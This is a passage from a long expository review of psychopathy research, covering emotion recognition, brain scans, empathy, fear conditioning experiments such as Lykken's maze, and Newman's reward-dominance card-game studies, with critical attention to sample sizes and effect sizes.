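The emotions affected vary from one sample to the next. Among 214 at-risk children aged 3 to 6, those rated more callous-unemotional were worse at recognising anger and happiness as well as fear and sadness. But in *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*, offenders with more callous traits were worse at recognising fear but no other emotion. Together, the studies support a modest difficulty in recognising other people's expressions, though they do not establish that it is limited to the expressions Blair's theory is about.

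### Telling boys to look at the eyes

A frightened person's eyes widen, and someone looking at the mouth can easily miss this. Mark Dadds and colleagues reported in 2006 that boys with callous-unemotional traits were poor at recognising fear when they could look wherever they liked, but that the problem disappeared when the experimenters told them to look at the eyes.

So the boys could tell what a frightened face meant, but they had not been looking at the eyes, which showed the fear. This fits both the amygdala's role in directing gaze to the eyes and the loop in Blair's account, in which a child who reacts weakly to distress pays less attention to it. The experiment can't show where the loop starts, because a weak reaction to other people's fear could be either the cause of looking away or the result of having done so throughout childhood.

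*The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* describes a 2019 study by Mowle and colleagues in which people with high psychopathy scores spent less time looking at emotional faces but identified the emotions as accurately as others did.

The instruction also doesn't show that the boys cared about what they saw, since naming an emotion correctly is easier than caring about it. Nobody in the playground tells a child to look at his victim's eyes, so if the treatment is to change how he behaves, he will have to look without being told and find what he sees unpleasant.

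### Brain scans of young people

Brain scans can measure a person's response to a frightened face without asking them to name the emotion. In 2008, Marsh and colleagues scanned 36 children and adolescents. Twelve had callous-unemotional traits and serious behaviour problems, twelve had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and twelve had neither. The amygdala responded less to fearful faces in the first group than in the other two, but there was no such difference for angry or neutral faces. In 2009, Alice Jones and colleagues found that the right amygdala also responded less to fearful faces in 17 boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits than in 13 other boys.

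In 2012, Essi Viding and colleagues showed boys fearful faces too briefly for them to notice. Among boys with conduct problems, those with high callous-unemotional traits had a weaker response in the right amygdala than those with low ones. Because the boys didn't notice the faces, it is harder to explain this difference as a choice to ignore them.

Two years later, Leah Lozier and colleagues scanned 30 young people with conduct problems. Those with more callous-unemotional traits tended to have a weaker amygdala response to other people's fear, once the researchers allowed for other behaviour problems. The weaker response statistically accounted for part of the link between the traits and planned aggression. Blair's theory predicts this, but the researchers measured everything at about the same time, so they could not tell whether the weak response came first.

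All four of these studies were small, so later researchers checked the result by pooling 23 scanning studies that compared 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without. The right amygdala responded less to both fearful faces and unpleasant pictures in those with conduct problems, but the left amygdala showed no difference.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the difference appeared only when the researchers looked at the amygdala specifically. When they searched the whole brain and corrected for the number of places tested, they found no difference in the response to fearful faces. Testing one region that a theory has picked out in advance is legitimate and gives a better chance of finding a small effect. Second, the amygdala was the only region that enough studies had reported in this way, so nobody could check whether other regions would have shown a similar difference.

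The second reason, which matters more for psychopathy, is that callous-unemotional traits made no detectable difference to the amygdala's response among the young people with conduct problems. If that is right, adolescents with conduct problems generally respond weakly to other people's fear, whether or not they have these traits, much as Marsh and Blair's analysis suggested that they recognize fear poorly.

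I would not be right to treat this as a refutation of Viding's result, however.

The pooled analysis compared average callous-unemotional scores across studies, so it was poorly suited to detecting differences between individual children. Viding compared the children directly, and an earlier pooled analysis did link callous-unemotional traits to a weaker amygdala response.

There is less evidence on pain. When people watch someone else in pain, some of the brain regions that respond to their own pain become active. Van Dongen describes an experiment in which volunteers felt a pinprick in their fingertips and then watched another person's hand receive one. Part of the anterior cingulate cortex became more active both times. In other experiments, researchers have found the same overlap in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain.

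Only three of the scanning comparisons in young people with conduct problems used pictures of pain. Those comparisons showed a reduced response near the front of the right temporal lobe, but not in the anterior insula or the part of the cingulate where the researchers had expected it. Three are too few to conclude much from either result.

### When psychopathic offenders try to empathise

In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues asked whether psychopathic offenders could respond to other people's pain if they tried. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched videos of one hand touching another, sometimes affectionately and sometimes painfully. The researchers also touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, to find out which brain regions responded when they felt the touch themselves.

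When they simply watched, the offenders showed less activity in these regions than the other men. The researchers then asked everyone to watch again and try to feel what the people in the videos were feeling. The offenders' responses rose, and the difference between the groups became much smaller.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopathic people cannot represent another person's pain. They seem able to, but they don't do it spontaneously. In the toy example, w would then depend on what the boy was trying to do. It could be low while he was trying to get the toy and higher if someone asked him to think about the girl. Newman's attention theory makes a related prediction.

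Blair's account of development would still hold if only the spontaneous response were weak. A child learns from his victims' distress during a quarrel, when nobody is asking him to empathise, so an ability to empathise that he never uses will not teach him anything. The experiment does, however, challenge the assumption that the fault is fixed.

On a more sceptical reading, someone who tries to imagine a blow to the hand may activate the brain regions that respond to such blows without feeling any concern for the person who was hit. A torturer needs to imagine pain in roughly this way. The scans could not show whether people shared the pain or only pictured it accurately, and only sharing it would make hurting others unpleasant.

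Drugs may also raise the response. Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata (2025), in *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, describe an experiment on violent men with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on persistent disregard for other people's rights. In those who were also psychopathic, the middle of the cingulate cortex responded less to the intensity of fear in a face. A nasal dose of the hormone oxytocin counteracted this. In children with conduct problems, though, a smaller dose did not change the amygdala's response to fearful faces.

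### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

Meffert's result bears on the distinction between cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is being moved by it. The two develop at different times. Van Dongen notes that infants become distressed when they hear another baby cry, long before they can reason well about other minds. Under Blair's theory, the fault lies in affective empathy, and psychopathic people should be fairly good at working out what others think and feel, as con men must be to deceive their victims.

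*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested the second half of this claim by pooling 42 studies with 7,463 participants. Theory of mind is the ability to work out other people's thoughts, intentions and feelings. In one common test, people choose the word that best describes the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. In another, they have to spot when a character in a story has said something tactless.

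People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse. The correlation was −0.126 (95% confidence interval −0.168 to −0.083), so the traits accounted for about 1.6% of the variation in scores. Most of the individual studies were far too small to detect this reliably, which helps explain why the literature looked contradictory. The median study had about a one in five chance of detecting it, and a study would need about 388 participants to have a four in five chance.

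The effect was similar in size for working out thoughts (−0.146) and working out feelings (−0.118), and the difference was not significant. The ability to work out feelings is called affective theory of mind. It is easy to confuse with affective empathy, but it only involves knowing what someone feels, so a person could get every answer right without being moved.

Song and colleagues found a slightly stronger association for interpersonal and affective traits (−0.130) than for impulsive and antisocial ones (−0.112), though the difference is too small to have much practical meaning. This result runs against the view, reported by Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues, that weak cognitive empathy is linked mainly to impulsive and antisocial traits.

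Cognitive empathy is therefore slightly impaired in psychopathy. The difference of 0.24 standard deviations in recognising facial expressions corresponds, for two groups of equal size, to a correlation of about 0.12, almost exactly what Song and colleagues found for theory of mind. Adults with psychopathy thus seem to be about as bad at naming expressions as they are at other ways of reading people. Because naming an expression is a test of cognitive empathy, the large literature on faces provides much less support for a specifically affective impairment than its size suggests. That support has to come from studies of skin conductance, startle and brain scans, which have smaller samples.

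### Interviews, questionnaires and women in prison

Some of the disagreement might come from how researchers measure psychopathy, because clinicians' ratings and people's own questionnaire answers can differ sharply. In some samples, the two share less than 3% of their variance on the interpersonal and affective traits. To find out whether this matters, researchers looked for studies that had used both methods on the same people and also tested their emotional responses. They found eight, with 131 results in total.

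Neither clinicians' ratings of psychopathy nor questionnaires predicted emotional responses. The pooled correlation was −0.03 for the ratings and 0.03 for the questionnaires, and both confidence intervals included zero. Factor 1 traits alone did not predict emotional responses either.

This result, published in 2025, is a reason not to assume that psychopathic people are unemotional in general. It is much weaker evidence about how they respond to other people's distress. The eight studies included gambling games, tests of impulsiveness and attempts to control one's own feelings, and the analysis left out bodily reactions and brain scans. Combining such different measures could easily hide a real deficit in the response to a crying child.

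Ramos, Lomba and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women*, gave two questionnaires to 144 men and 113 women in Portuguese prisons. One measured psychopathic traits, and the other measured the prisoners' difficulties with their own emotions, such as avoiding them or being unable to control them. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits reported more difficulties. The traits explained an extra 4.7% of the variation in these difficulties after allowing for age, sex, education and other background factors. Affective traits had the strongest association, at 6.8%. The researchers found no evidence that the association differed between men and women.

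The most consistent link was with trouble controlling strong emotions, which does not fit the popular picture of psychopaths as people who have none. But the prisoners described only their own feelings, and the study did not measure how they reacted to other people's. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that women with more psychopathic traits show a smaller increase in startle when they see others in distress, which is closer to what Blair's theory predicts.

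## Fear conditioning and the anticipation of harm to oneself

Decades before Blair, the American psychologist David Lykken proposed the low-fear hypothesis, which holds that psychopathic people do not become afraid when punishment is coming. Most children who have been sent to their room for grabbing toys feel slightly anxious the next time they want to grab one, and the anxiety helps to hold them back. A child who feels no anxiety lacks this restraint. According to Marsh, researchers began to focus on fear because psychopathic offenders are particularly likely to reoffend, which suggests that the threat of another sentence does little to deter them.

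The missing signal in Lykken's theory is fear for oneself, while in Blair's it is mainly another person's distress. In the toy example, suppose the girl's tears do not matter to the boy, but an adult who catches him gives him a scolding worth −3f, where f is how strongly he fears a scolding. If an adult catches him half the time, grabbing is worth 1 − 1.5f on average. That is −0.5 for a boy with f = 1 and 0.7 for a boy with f = 0.2, so the first learns to leave toys alone and the second does not. Lykken and Blair would expect the same behaviour up to this point. Their theories differ once the boy can tell whether an adult is watching, because the girl cries whether or not one is there. Grabbing is then worth −2 to the first boy in front of an adult and 1 behind the adult's back, so fear of punishment teaches him only to avoid grabbing toys while an adult is watching.

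Experiments on fear cannot easily show which theory is right, because Blair's wider model also predicts weak fear conditioning. But if psychopathic people learn to fear a shock as well as anyone else, that is evidence against both theories.

### Lykken's maze

Lykken tested his idea in his doctoral research at the University of Minnesota, published in 1957. He compared criminals who fitted Cleckley's description of a psychopath with criminals who did not, whom he regarded as neurotic, and with noncriminals.

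He built a "mental maze" partly from the components of a pinball machine, as Don Fowles recounts in the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998* (1998). The maze had 20 steps, each with four levers. The correct lever moved the player on to the next step, and one of the three wrong levers gave a strong electric shock. Each player went through the same sequence 20 times.

All the participants knew that they had to find the correct levers. As Blain explains in *Avoidance-Learning Deficits in Criminal Offenders* (1974), Lykken did not tell them that they could avoid the shocks by choosing which wrong levers to press. Someone who ignored the shocks would get one with about a third of their mistakes, while someone who learned from them would still make mistakes, but on the harmless levers.

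All three groups were equally fast at the main task, learning the correct sequence, so the psychopathic criminals can't have been slow learners or uninterested in the maze. But unlike the non-criminals and the neurotic criminals, they did not learn to avoid the levers that gave shocks.

Lykken also ran a conditioning test in which a buzzer came before a shock. Fowles reports that the psychopathic group had a weaker skin response to the buzzer. Blain, however, citing the 1955 dissertation, reports that psychopaths were slightly but not significantly more reactive than normal people, and that Lykken thought problems with the method made the data hard to interpret. Fowles and Blain may be describing different measures, such as the response to the buzzer and general reactivity. Either way, the maze test is the stronger part of the study.

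Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané repeated the maze experiment in 1964 and got essentially the same result. They also found that psychopathic prisoners were better at avoiding the shocks after an injection of adrenalin. If that effect is real, these men could learn from shocks in the right bodily state. Schoenherr also tried to repeat the experiment that year and found no deficit. But Schoenherr had changed the task so that people could avoid a shock only by giving up a response they had already learned was correct, and Blain argues that this put everyone in a double bind.

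In 1970 Schmauk tried three kinds of punishment in a modified version of the maze: a shock, the experimenter saying "wrong", and the loss of money. Psychopathic people failed to avoid the first two but learned to avoid losing money as well as other people did. According to Arnett and Smith (1992), their skin conductance was lower than other people's before a response that might bring a shock or a "wrong", but not when money was at stake. These results suggest that the size of the deficit depends on how much psychopathic people care about what they stand to lose, and are hard to explain if they are insensitive to every kind of punishment.

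Blain selected New York prisoners who failed to avoid shocks in this kind of task but improved after an adrenalin injection, and compared them with prisoners who had learned normally. The poor learners showed no more evidence of psychopathy than the others, and they could learn to avoid a punishment that fell on someone else. Plenty of prisoners therefore do badly in the maze without being psychopathic, and their poor performance does not make them indifferent to other people's pain.

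### Waiting for a shock

In the maze, people have to work out which levers give shocks. In 1965 Hare removed the need to learn this by telling people in advance when the shock would come. The numbers 1 to 12 appeared one after another, and the shock came at 8. Hare compared ten people who scored high on the "psychopathic deviate" scale of a standard personality questionnaire with ten who scored low. As the shock approached, the low scorers' skin conductance began to rise earlier, and it rose faster and further.

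The high scorers had the same information about the shock, so ignorance can't explain the difference. But the study had only 20 participants, and it used a questionnaire scale, which is a poor substitute for the clinical assessment that Hare later developed.

In another experiment from this period, people chose between having a shock at once and having it ten seconds later. Those without psychopathy chose the immediate shock 82.3% of the time, while twelve psychopathic criminals chose it 55.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The low-fear hypothesis predicts this result, because people who don't find waiting unpleasant have no reason to shorten it. The experiment is also useful evidence because it measures people's choices and doesn't depend on how much they sweat.

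Hare and Michael Quinn published a conditioning study of 54 prisoners in 1971. *The Prison Dynograph*, a chapter in a critical history of emotion research, describes the procedure. The men heard three ten-second tones, one followed by a shock, one by a picture of a naked woman and one by nothing. The psychopathic men's skin conductance showed less anticipation of the shock than the other men's, but the groups' heart rates did not differ. The pictures had little effect on anyone, so the experiment could not show whether psychopathic men anticipated pleasant things normally.

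Hare and Quinn suggested that the heart rates showed that both groups were paying attention, while the skin conductance showed that only the non-psychopathic men were afraid. This is possible, but they had no independent evidence that heart rate reflected attention and skin conductance reflected fear.

Heart rate findings from other studies are also a problem for the low-fear hypothesis. *Fear conditioning in psychopaths* (Rothemund, Ziegler and colleagues, 2012) cites work from the 1970s in which psychopathic men's hearts sped up more than other men's while they waited for something unpleasant, so they were not indifferent to it. Ogloff and Wong, who recorded both heart rate and sweating in 1990, interpreted the pattern as a way of coping. Lykken himself studied a related ability he called preception, which lets people react less to a shock when a warning gives them time to prepare. Fowles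 reports that psychopathic people are good at this. If they are, some of them may sweat less before a shock because bracing themselves for it works.

Even so, the weak skin response is one of the more dependable findings about psychopathy. In 2004, Verona, Patrick and colleagues described it as consistent across earlier studies that used a signal for a shock or a loud noise.

One of Hare's later experiments bears directly on the difference between Lykken's theory and Blair's. Pairs of prisoners took turns giving each other shocks, and Hare measured each man's skin response when he or his partner was about to be shocked. Psychopathic prisoners responded less than the others, and the difference was greatest when they were about to be shocked themselves. If indifference to victims were the main problem, one might expect the difference to be greatest when the partner was about to be shocked.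 The result does not settle the matter, because most people probably react less to a shock meant for someone else, which leaves less room for a difference between groups.

### Knowing which face means pain

Three experiments by overlapping groups of researchers in Germany measured other responses as well as sweating. In the first, published in 2002, Herta Flor and colleagues used an unpleasant smell instead of a shock. Psychopathic men showed weaker bodily signs of conditioning than healthy men, but their brain waves suggested that they took in the warning signal at least as well. Rothemund and colleagues, including Flor, later conceded that this did not truly test fear, because a bad smell may cause disgust instead.

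In the second study, *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, Birbaumer, Veit and colleagues (2005) scanned the brains of ten psychopathic offenders and ten healthy men from the community while they looked at neutral faces, some of which were followed by pain. In the healthy men, the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and two connected regions came to respond more to the faces that predicted pain. The psychopathic men had no significant activity in this circuit. They also did not begin to sweat at those faces or rate them as more unpleasant, although they knew as well as the healthy men which faces came before the pain.

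Rothemund and colleagues then tested 11 psychopathic men and 11 healthy men with two faces and a painful shock to the finger. During the main part of the experiment, each face appeared 48 times, one always ending with a shock and the other never. Occasional bursts of noise made the men blink. The healthy men blinked harder when looking at the face paired with the shock. The psychopathic men did not, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.006). Both groups expected the shock after that face and came to rate it as more unpleasant and more arousing than the other.

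The psychopathic men had worked out the danger but did not blink harder. Sevenster and colleagues found the reverse in some of their students, who blinked harder at the dangerous pattern without having worked out that it was dangerous. It seems that knowing about a danger and physically preparing for it can each happen without the other.

The evidence on skin conductance is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that psychopathic men showed no conditioned response on this measure. According to the detailed results, they sweated less than the healthy men throughout, including in the first phase, before either face predicted anything. But the two groups combined sweated more at the dangerous face, and the paper reports no significant difference between the groups in how much more. The psychopathic men may therefore have learned which face to fear, even though they sweated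 less overall.

Another possible explanation is that the psychopathic men found the shock less unpleasant. They rated it as less unpleasant than the other group did in the first phase, although both groups began to feel pain at about the same current. In the update rule, a less unpleasant shock would make r smaller, so the psychopathic men would have less to learn even with a normal learning rate. The ratings did not differ in the later phases, so this can be only part of the explanation.

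With 10 or 11 men in each group, an experiment will reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one and a quarter standard deviations. Experiments this small also tend to exaggerate the differences they do find. Rothemund's psychopathic men were offenders on bail or parole, while the healthy men had answered notices at a university and in supermarkets, so differences other than psychopathy could have contributed to the result.

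### Primary and secondary psychopathy

Researchers have long suspected that psychopathy has more than one cause. Those they call primary psychopaths have little anxiety and seem to have been born callous. Secondary psychopaths behave in much the same way but are anxious, and their problems seem to have developed over time, often after trauma or maltreatment. The low-fear hypothesis is meant to apply to primary psychopaths. In a 1995 book, Lykken similarly distinguished psychopaths, who are born with little fear, from "sociopaths", whose antisocial behavior he attributed to poor parenting.

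Schultz and colleagues tested both primary and secondary psychopaths in a Wisconsin prison. The 19 psychopathic men had PCL-R scores of at least 30, and the 31 comparison men, from the same prison, had scores of 20 or less. This is a much better comparison than the one in the German experiments. The researchers split the psychopathic men near the middle of their scores on an anxiety questionnaire, which gave ten primary and nine secondary psychopaths. In the scanner, the men saw two abstract pictures, one of which ended in a shock to the ankle, and moved a cursor to show how likely they thought a shock was.

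All the groups learned which picture signalled the shock. The psychopathic men as a whole did not differ from the other prisoners in skin conductance. Among the primary psychopaths, who had low anxiety, skin conductance differed between the pictures, but the response was weak among the secondary psychopaths, who had high anxiety. Schultz and colleagues concluded that primary psychopaths learn fear normally, and that secondary psychopaths may explain the weak responses in earlier studies.

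The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The relationship between anxiety and skin conductance differed between psychopathic and non-psychopathic men (p = 0.03), but the direct comparison between ten primary and nine secondary psychopaths was not significant (p = 0.068). Findings from other studies conflict on which type has the deficit. Lykken's neurotic criminals avoided the shocks, and Schmauk found the weak skin response in primary psychopaths. However, Schultz and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which only anxious psychopaths had weak skin responses to threat.

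Part of the confusion may come from the word "anxiety". Most questionnaires measure how much people worry or feel distressed. Lykken thought these measured neuroticism, and he wrote his own questionnaire about whether anxiety affects what people do. In his data, scores on it were more closely related to poor conditioning than scores on a standard anxiety scale. Someone can worry about money and still walk calmly into a fight, so a high score on a standard scale does not show that a person has a normal fear of danger.

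The brain scans contradicted the low-fear hypothesis more directly. The left amygdala's response differed more between the two pictures in the psychopathic men than in the other prisoners, by about one standard deviation, whether or not they were anxious. But this was partly because the other prisoners' amygdalas did not respond significantly more to the dangerous picture, although these prisoners had learned which one it was. The result is weaker evidence because it is unclear whether the amygdala reliably responds during conditioning in healthy people.

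The experiment also had only five conditioning trials, and the men were supposed to be looking at the pictures. Schultz and colleagues point out that psychopathic offenders often react normally to a threat at the centre of their attention, which fits Newman's theory better than Lykken's. Still, neither Lykken nor Blair would have predicted that psychopathic men would learn to fear a shock and that their amygdalas would respond as they did so.

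### The link with callous traits

Small experiments have contradicted each other, so it helps to pool their results. Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, in *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019), combined 12 studies with a total of 1,112 male offenders whom clinicians had assessed for psychopathy. Each study measured a bodily or brain response to something threatening or unpleasant. The researchers analysed the two factors of psychopathy separately.

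| Psychopathy score | Studies | Correlation with response to threat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective traits) | 12 | −0.22 | −0.28 to −0.17 |
| Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial lifestyle) | 9 | −0.005 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Total | 12 | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.04 |

Men with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses, and this was fairly consistent across studies. Factor 2 scores made no difference. The Factor 2 analysis covered only 801 men because three studies reported a non-significant result without enough figures to include.

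This pattern may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Schultz and colleagues selected men by their total score, which had almost no relationship with responses to threat. A man can reach a total of 30 with as few as 6 of the 16 points for Factor 1. Rothemund and colleagues selected men by their Factor 1 scores, which averaged 12, although the men's average total was only 24.7. Their experiment therefore used a looser definition of psychopathy than Schultz's but concentrated on the traits that seem to matter.

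Chance may be just as important. A correlation of −0.22 corresponds to a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between two equal groups. An experiment would need nearly 80 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. None of the conditioning experiments with faces or pictures had close to that many, so we should expect contradictory results even if the deficit is real.

The pooled result is limited evidence about fear conditioning, because only four of the 12 studies used conditioning, with 318 men between them. In seven others the men looked at pictures, and in one they responded to emotional words. Six of the 12 studies measured the startle blink, and only one, with 14 men, measured skin conductance. Many of the correlations came from statistical models that adjusted for other traits, and Kozhuharova and colleagues note that adjusting for Factor 2 makes the link with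 Factor 1 stronger. The unadjusted correlation may therefore be weaker than −0.22.

Kozhuharova and colleagues suggest that men with high Factor 1 scores will not be able to use unpleasant experiences to shape their behaviour, and that treatment therefore needs other methods. That conclusion is much too strong for a correlation of −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in responses. Many men with high scores must react to threats as strongly as the average offender.

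### Bodily reactions and felt fear

The body's rapid response to danger and the conscious feeling of fear usually occur together, but they are distinct. When a child runs into the road, a driver may brake before noticing that he is frightened. In 2016 Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil reviewed the research on psychopathy to ask whether psychopathic people have a weak automatic response to threat, a weak experience of fear, or both. According to Kozhuharova and colleagues, the review found that the automatic response is impaired. Unlike the later analysis of offenders, the review found no significant link with either factor, perhaps because it also included students and other people who had rated their own psychopathy.

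Rothemund's experiment fits this conclusion. The psychopathic men did not blink harder at the dangerous face, but they came to rate it as unpleasant and arousing as the healthy men did. They also reported as much general anxiety as the healthy men, and more negative emotion. But the men in Birbaumer's experiment did not come to find the dangerous faces more unpleasant, so the evidence from ratings is mixed.

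Marsh argues that people with psychopathy also feel less fear. In one of her studies, adolescents with psychopathic traits described frightening things that had happened to them. Judges rated these events as no less frightening than those other adolescents described, but the adolescents with psychopathic traits remembered fewer physical symptoms, such as tense muscles or changes in breathing. They also said they felt fear less often and less intensely in daily life, and two said they had never felt it. Marsh also quotes a bank robber interviewed by Hare who could not understand why a teller had vomited at the sight of his gun. He supposed he would be afraid in the teller's place, but when Hare asked how he would feel, he could only talk about what he would do.

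Someone who notices fewer physical symptoms may be accurately reporting a weak automatic response, which would support Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues. Questionnaires are even harder to interpret. Several count fearlessness as part of psychopathy, so agreeing with statements such as "What scares others usually doesn't scare me" raises a person's psychopathy score. It would be circular to use the same answers as evidence that psychopathic people lack fear.

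It is also possible that some people with psychopathy feel aroused by danger and enjoy it. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal of fear-evoking stimuli* (2025) links these traits to enjoying fear. For such people, the pounding heart that deters others would be part of the appeal of danger.

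## Reward-dominant responding and the attention account

Psychologists use the term reward-dominant responding when a person keeps pursuing a reward despite mounting punishments. The same act can bring both, as when someone snatches a phone in the street and is arrested for it. In Lykken's maze, the levers that gave shocks never gave anything else, so players had no reward to tempt them into pressing those levers. Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, has argued since the 1980s that psychopathic people can learn from punishment but often fail to while pursuing a goal.

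Newman started with animals that had damage to the septum, a small region near the middle of the brain. As he recalls in *Ask the Expert*, an interview about his work, these animals fail to hold back responses that bring punishment, fail to wait for delayed rewards and sometimes lash out. In 1980 he and Ethan Gorenstein pointed out that psychopathic people have similar problems. The animals did respond to punishment when no reward was on offer, which suggested that psychopathic people might too. This similarity in behaviour is not evidence that psychopathic people have a damaged septum.

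### Losing money with and without a prize

In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), Newman and David Kosson gave 60 white male prisoners a computer game. Numbers appeared one at a time, and the men had to learn by trial and error which ones to respond to. In one version, a correct response won money and a wrong one lost money. In the other, they could only lose money, either by responding to a wrong number or by failing to respond to a right one.

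The psychopathic men responded to more of the losing numbers than the other prisoners did when they could win money (p < 0.05), but they did as well as the others when they could only lose it.

The low-fear hypothesis does not easily explain this, because a person who does not fear punishment should do badly in both versions. The result also suggests another reading of Schmauk's experiment, in which psychopathic people failed to avoid shocks but learned to avoid losing money. They may have learned because the levers that cost them money offered no winnings, rather than because they cared about money and not about pain. When Newman and two colleagues added winnings to a task of this kind in 1985, psychopathic delinquents did worse than others even though the punishment was a loss of money.

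Later experiments gave less clear results. In a 1993 experiment, psychopathic men learned to avoid the punished responses as well as the comparison group did, but they had lower heart rates and fewer skin responses after a punishment. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that the men were relatively unresponsive to punishment, which is closer to Lykken's view than to Newman's. In *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning*, Epstein, Poythress and Brandon found that offenders who reported more psychopathic traits responded more often when they should have held back. However, intelligence confounded the link, so some of these offenders may have been slower to work out which responses were wrong.

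### When to stop playing cards

In 1987 Newman, Patterson and Kosson used a card game in which the players' only decision was when to stop. A computer deals from a pack of 100 cards. *Perseveración de respuesta y psicopatía subclínica* (Ribes Guardiola, Poy Gil and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which a picture card wins ten cents, a number card loses ten cents, and the player can quit at any point after the first card. On average, nine of the first ten cards win, then eight of the next ten, and so on until the last ten, which all lose.

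If p is the chance of winning, a card is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 coins on average.

| Cards | Chance of winning | Average gain per card | Average total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 0.8 | 8 |
| 11–20 | 80% | 0.6 | 14 |
| 21–30 | 70% | 0.4 | 18 |
| 31–40 | 60% | 0.2 | 20 |
| 41–50 | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 51–60 | 40% | −0.2 | 18 |
| 61–70 | 30% | −0.4 | 14 |
| 71–80 | 20% | −0.6 | 8 |
| 81–90 | 10% | −0.8 | 0 |
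| 91–100 | 0% | −1 | −10 |

The best time to stop is between the 40th and 50th cards, with a profit of 20 coins. Someone who plays the whole pack loses ten coins.

The players have to discover this from the results, and the early winnings are misleading. They win on 35 of the first 50 cards, or 70%. Someone who judged the game by its whole history would keep playing until the 90th card, when wins and losses are equal and the profit is gone. Recent cards are a better guide. If every card gave exactly its average result, the update rule with a learning rate of 0.2 would produce a negative expectation at the 51st card.

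When they played at their own pace, the psychopathic prisoners played more cards than the others and finished with less money. In another condition, Newman and his colleagues made everyone wait five seconds after each card. With this delay, the two groups did not differ in how long they played or how much they won.

The number of cards played could not alone have explained why the psychopathic men kept playing, because weak sensitivity to punishment, strong sensitivity to reward and poor attention to losses can all produce the same number. Suppose a loss matters only half as much to a player as a win does. If p is the chance of winning, a card is worth p − 0.5(1 − p) to him. This is positive at a 40% chance of winning but negative at 30%, so he stops after 60 cards. A player also stops after 60 if losses matter normally but wins count double, or if he values both correctly but fails to notice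 every second loss.

The pause is more informative. Waiting five seconds gives a player time to take in that he has just lost a coin, without changing what the coin is worth. Newman's group interpreted the result this way, but a pause might also let the excitement of winning die down.

A Spanish team led by Javier Moltó repeated the game with prisoners in 2007 and timed how long they took to play the next card. Again the psychopathic men played more cards and won less. Men who played the next card quickly tended to do badly, whether they had just won or lost. If the problem were specific to losses, speed after a win should matter less. The prisoners seem to have been hasty in general, and a forced pause would help anyone who is hasty.

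Men with higher Factor 2 scores played worse, particularly those rated higher for an impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle. Kozhuharova and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for bodily responses to threat, which were weaker in men with high Factor 1 scores and unrelated to Factor 2. Playing too many cards and responding weakly to threat may therefore be separate problems that happen to occur together in some psychopathic people.

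Playing on too long is also common in people who are not psychopathic. Ribes Guardiola and colleagues list studies that found it in children with conduct disorder, aggressive children and pathological gamblers. An experiment with women in institutions did not find it in those who were psychopathic. When Ribes Guardiola and colleagues studied male students, total psychopathy scores did not predict how long the 62 men in the analysis played. One subscale did, accounting for 11.6% of the variation in the number of cards played, but it measures a carefree failure to plan ahead, which is nearly the same thing as playing too many cards.

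### Small losses and large ones

In 2004 Blair and colleagues varied the size of rewards and punishments in a passive avoidance game played by 19 psychopathic men and 21 comparison men. Responding to a number won or lost 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points. The psychopathic men made more passive avoidance errors. The comparison men were better at avoiding large losses than small ones, but the size of the loss made no clear difference to the psychopathic men. The size of the reward affected both groups.

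This supports Blair's theory better than the ordinary version of the game does, because it suggests an imbalance between punishment and reward. Someone who noticed only half of the losses should still learn more from losing 2,000 points than from losing one point. But with 19 men, it is hard to tell whether there is no effect or just a small one.

*Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (De Brito, Viding and colleagues, 2013) used the same point values with 17 violent offenders who had both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 28 who had the disorder without psychopathy, and 21 healthy men with no criminal record. The two groups of offenders did not differ in passive avoidance errors, although the researchers had expected the psychopathic offenders to make the most. Both groups tended to make more errors than the healthy men, but the overall difference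 between the three groups just missed significance (p = 0.06).

The abstract nevertheless states that the offenders failed to learn from punishment, which is a stronger claim than that result supports. The comparison between psychopathic and non-psychopathic offenders matters more here. If it is right, poor learning from punishment is associated with a long history of violence, whether or not a man is also psychopathic. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between them.

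De Brito's team also did not reproduce Blair's result on the size of punishments. The size of the loss made no difference to anyone, including the healthy men, so the experiment could not show whether psychopathic men are unusual in ignoring it.

### A stronger pull of reward

If rewards attract psychopathic people more than others, that would explain why they did badly only when Newman and Kosson gave them something to win. In 2010 Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues looked for a biological basis for this in dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal rewards and prediction errors. They gave amphetamine, which makes the brain release dopamine, to volunteers from the community and measured the release with a scanner. Volunteers with more impulsive and antisocial traits released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. This region was also more active in people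 with these traits when they expected to win money.

Other findings on dopamine are inconsistent. *Born this way?*, a review of the causes of psychopathy, contrasts Buckholtz's result with a study in which people with antisocial personalities had less sensitive dopamine receptors. A third study linked high dopamine turnover to aggression. The reviewers suggest that the researchers may have been studying impulsivity and aggression rather than psychopathy. That would fit Buckholtz's result, which concerned the impulsive traits.

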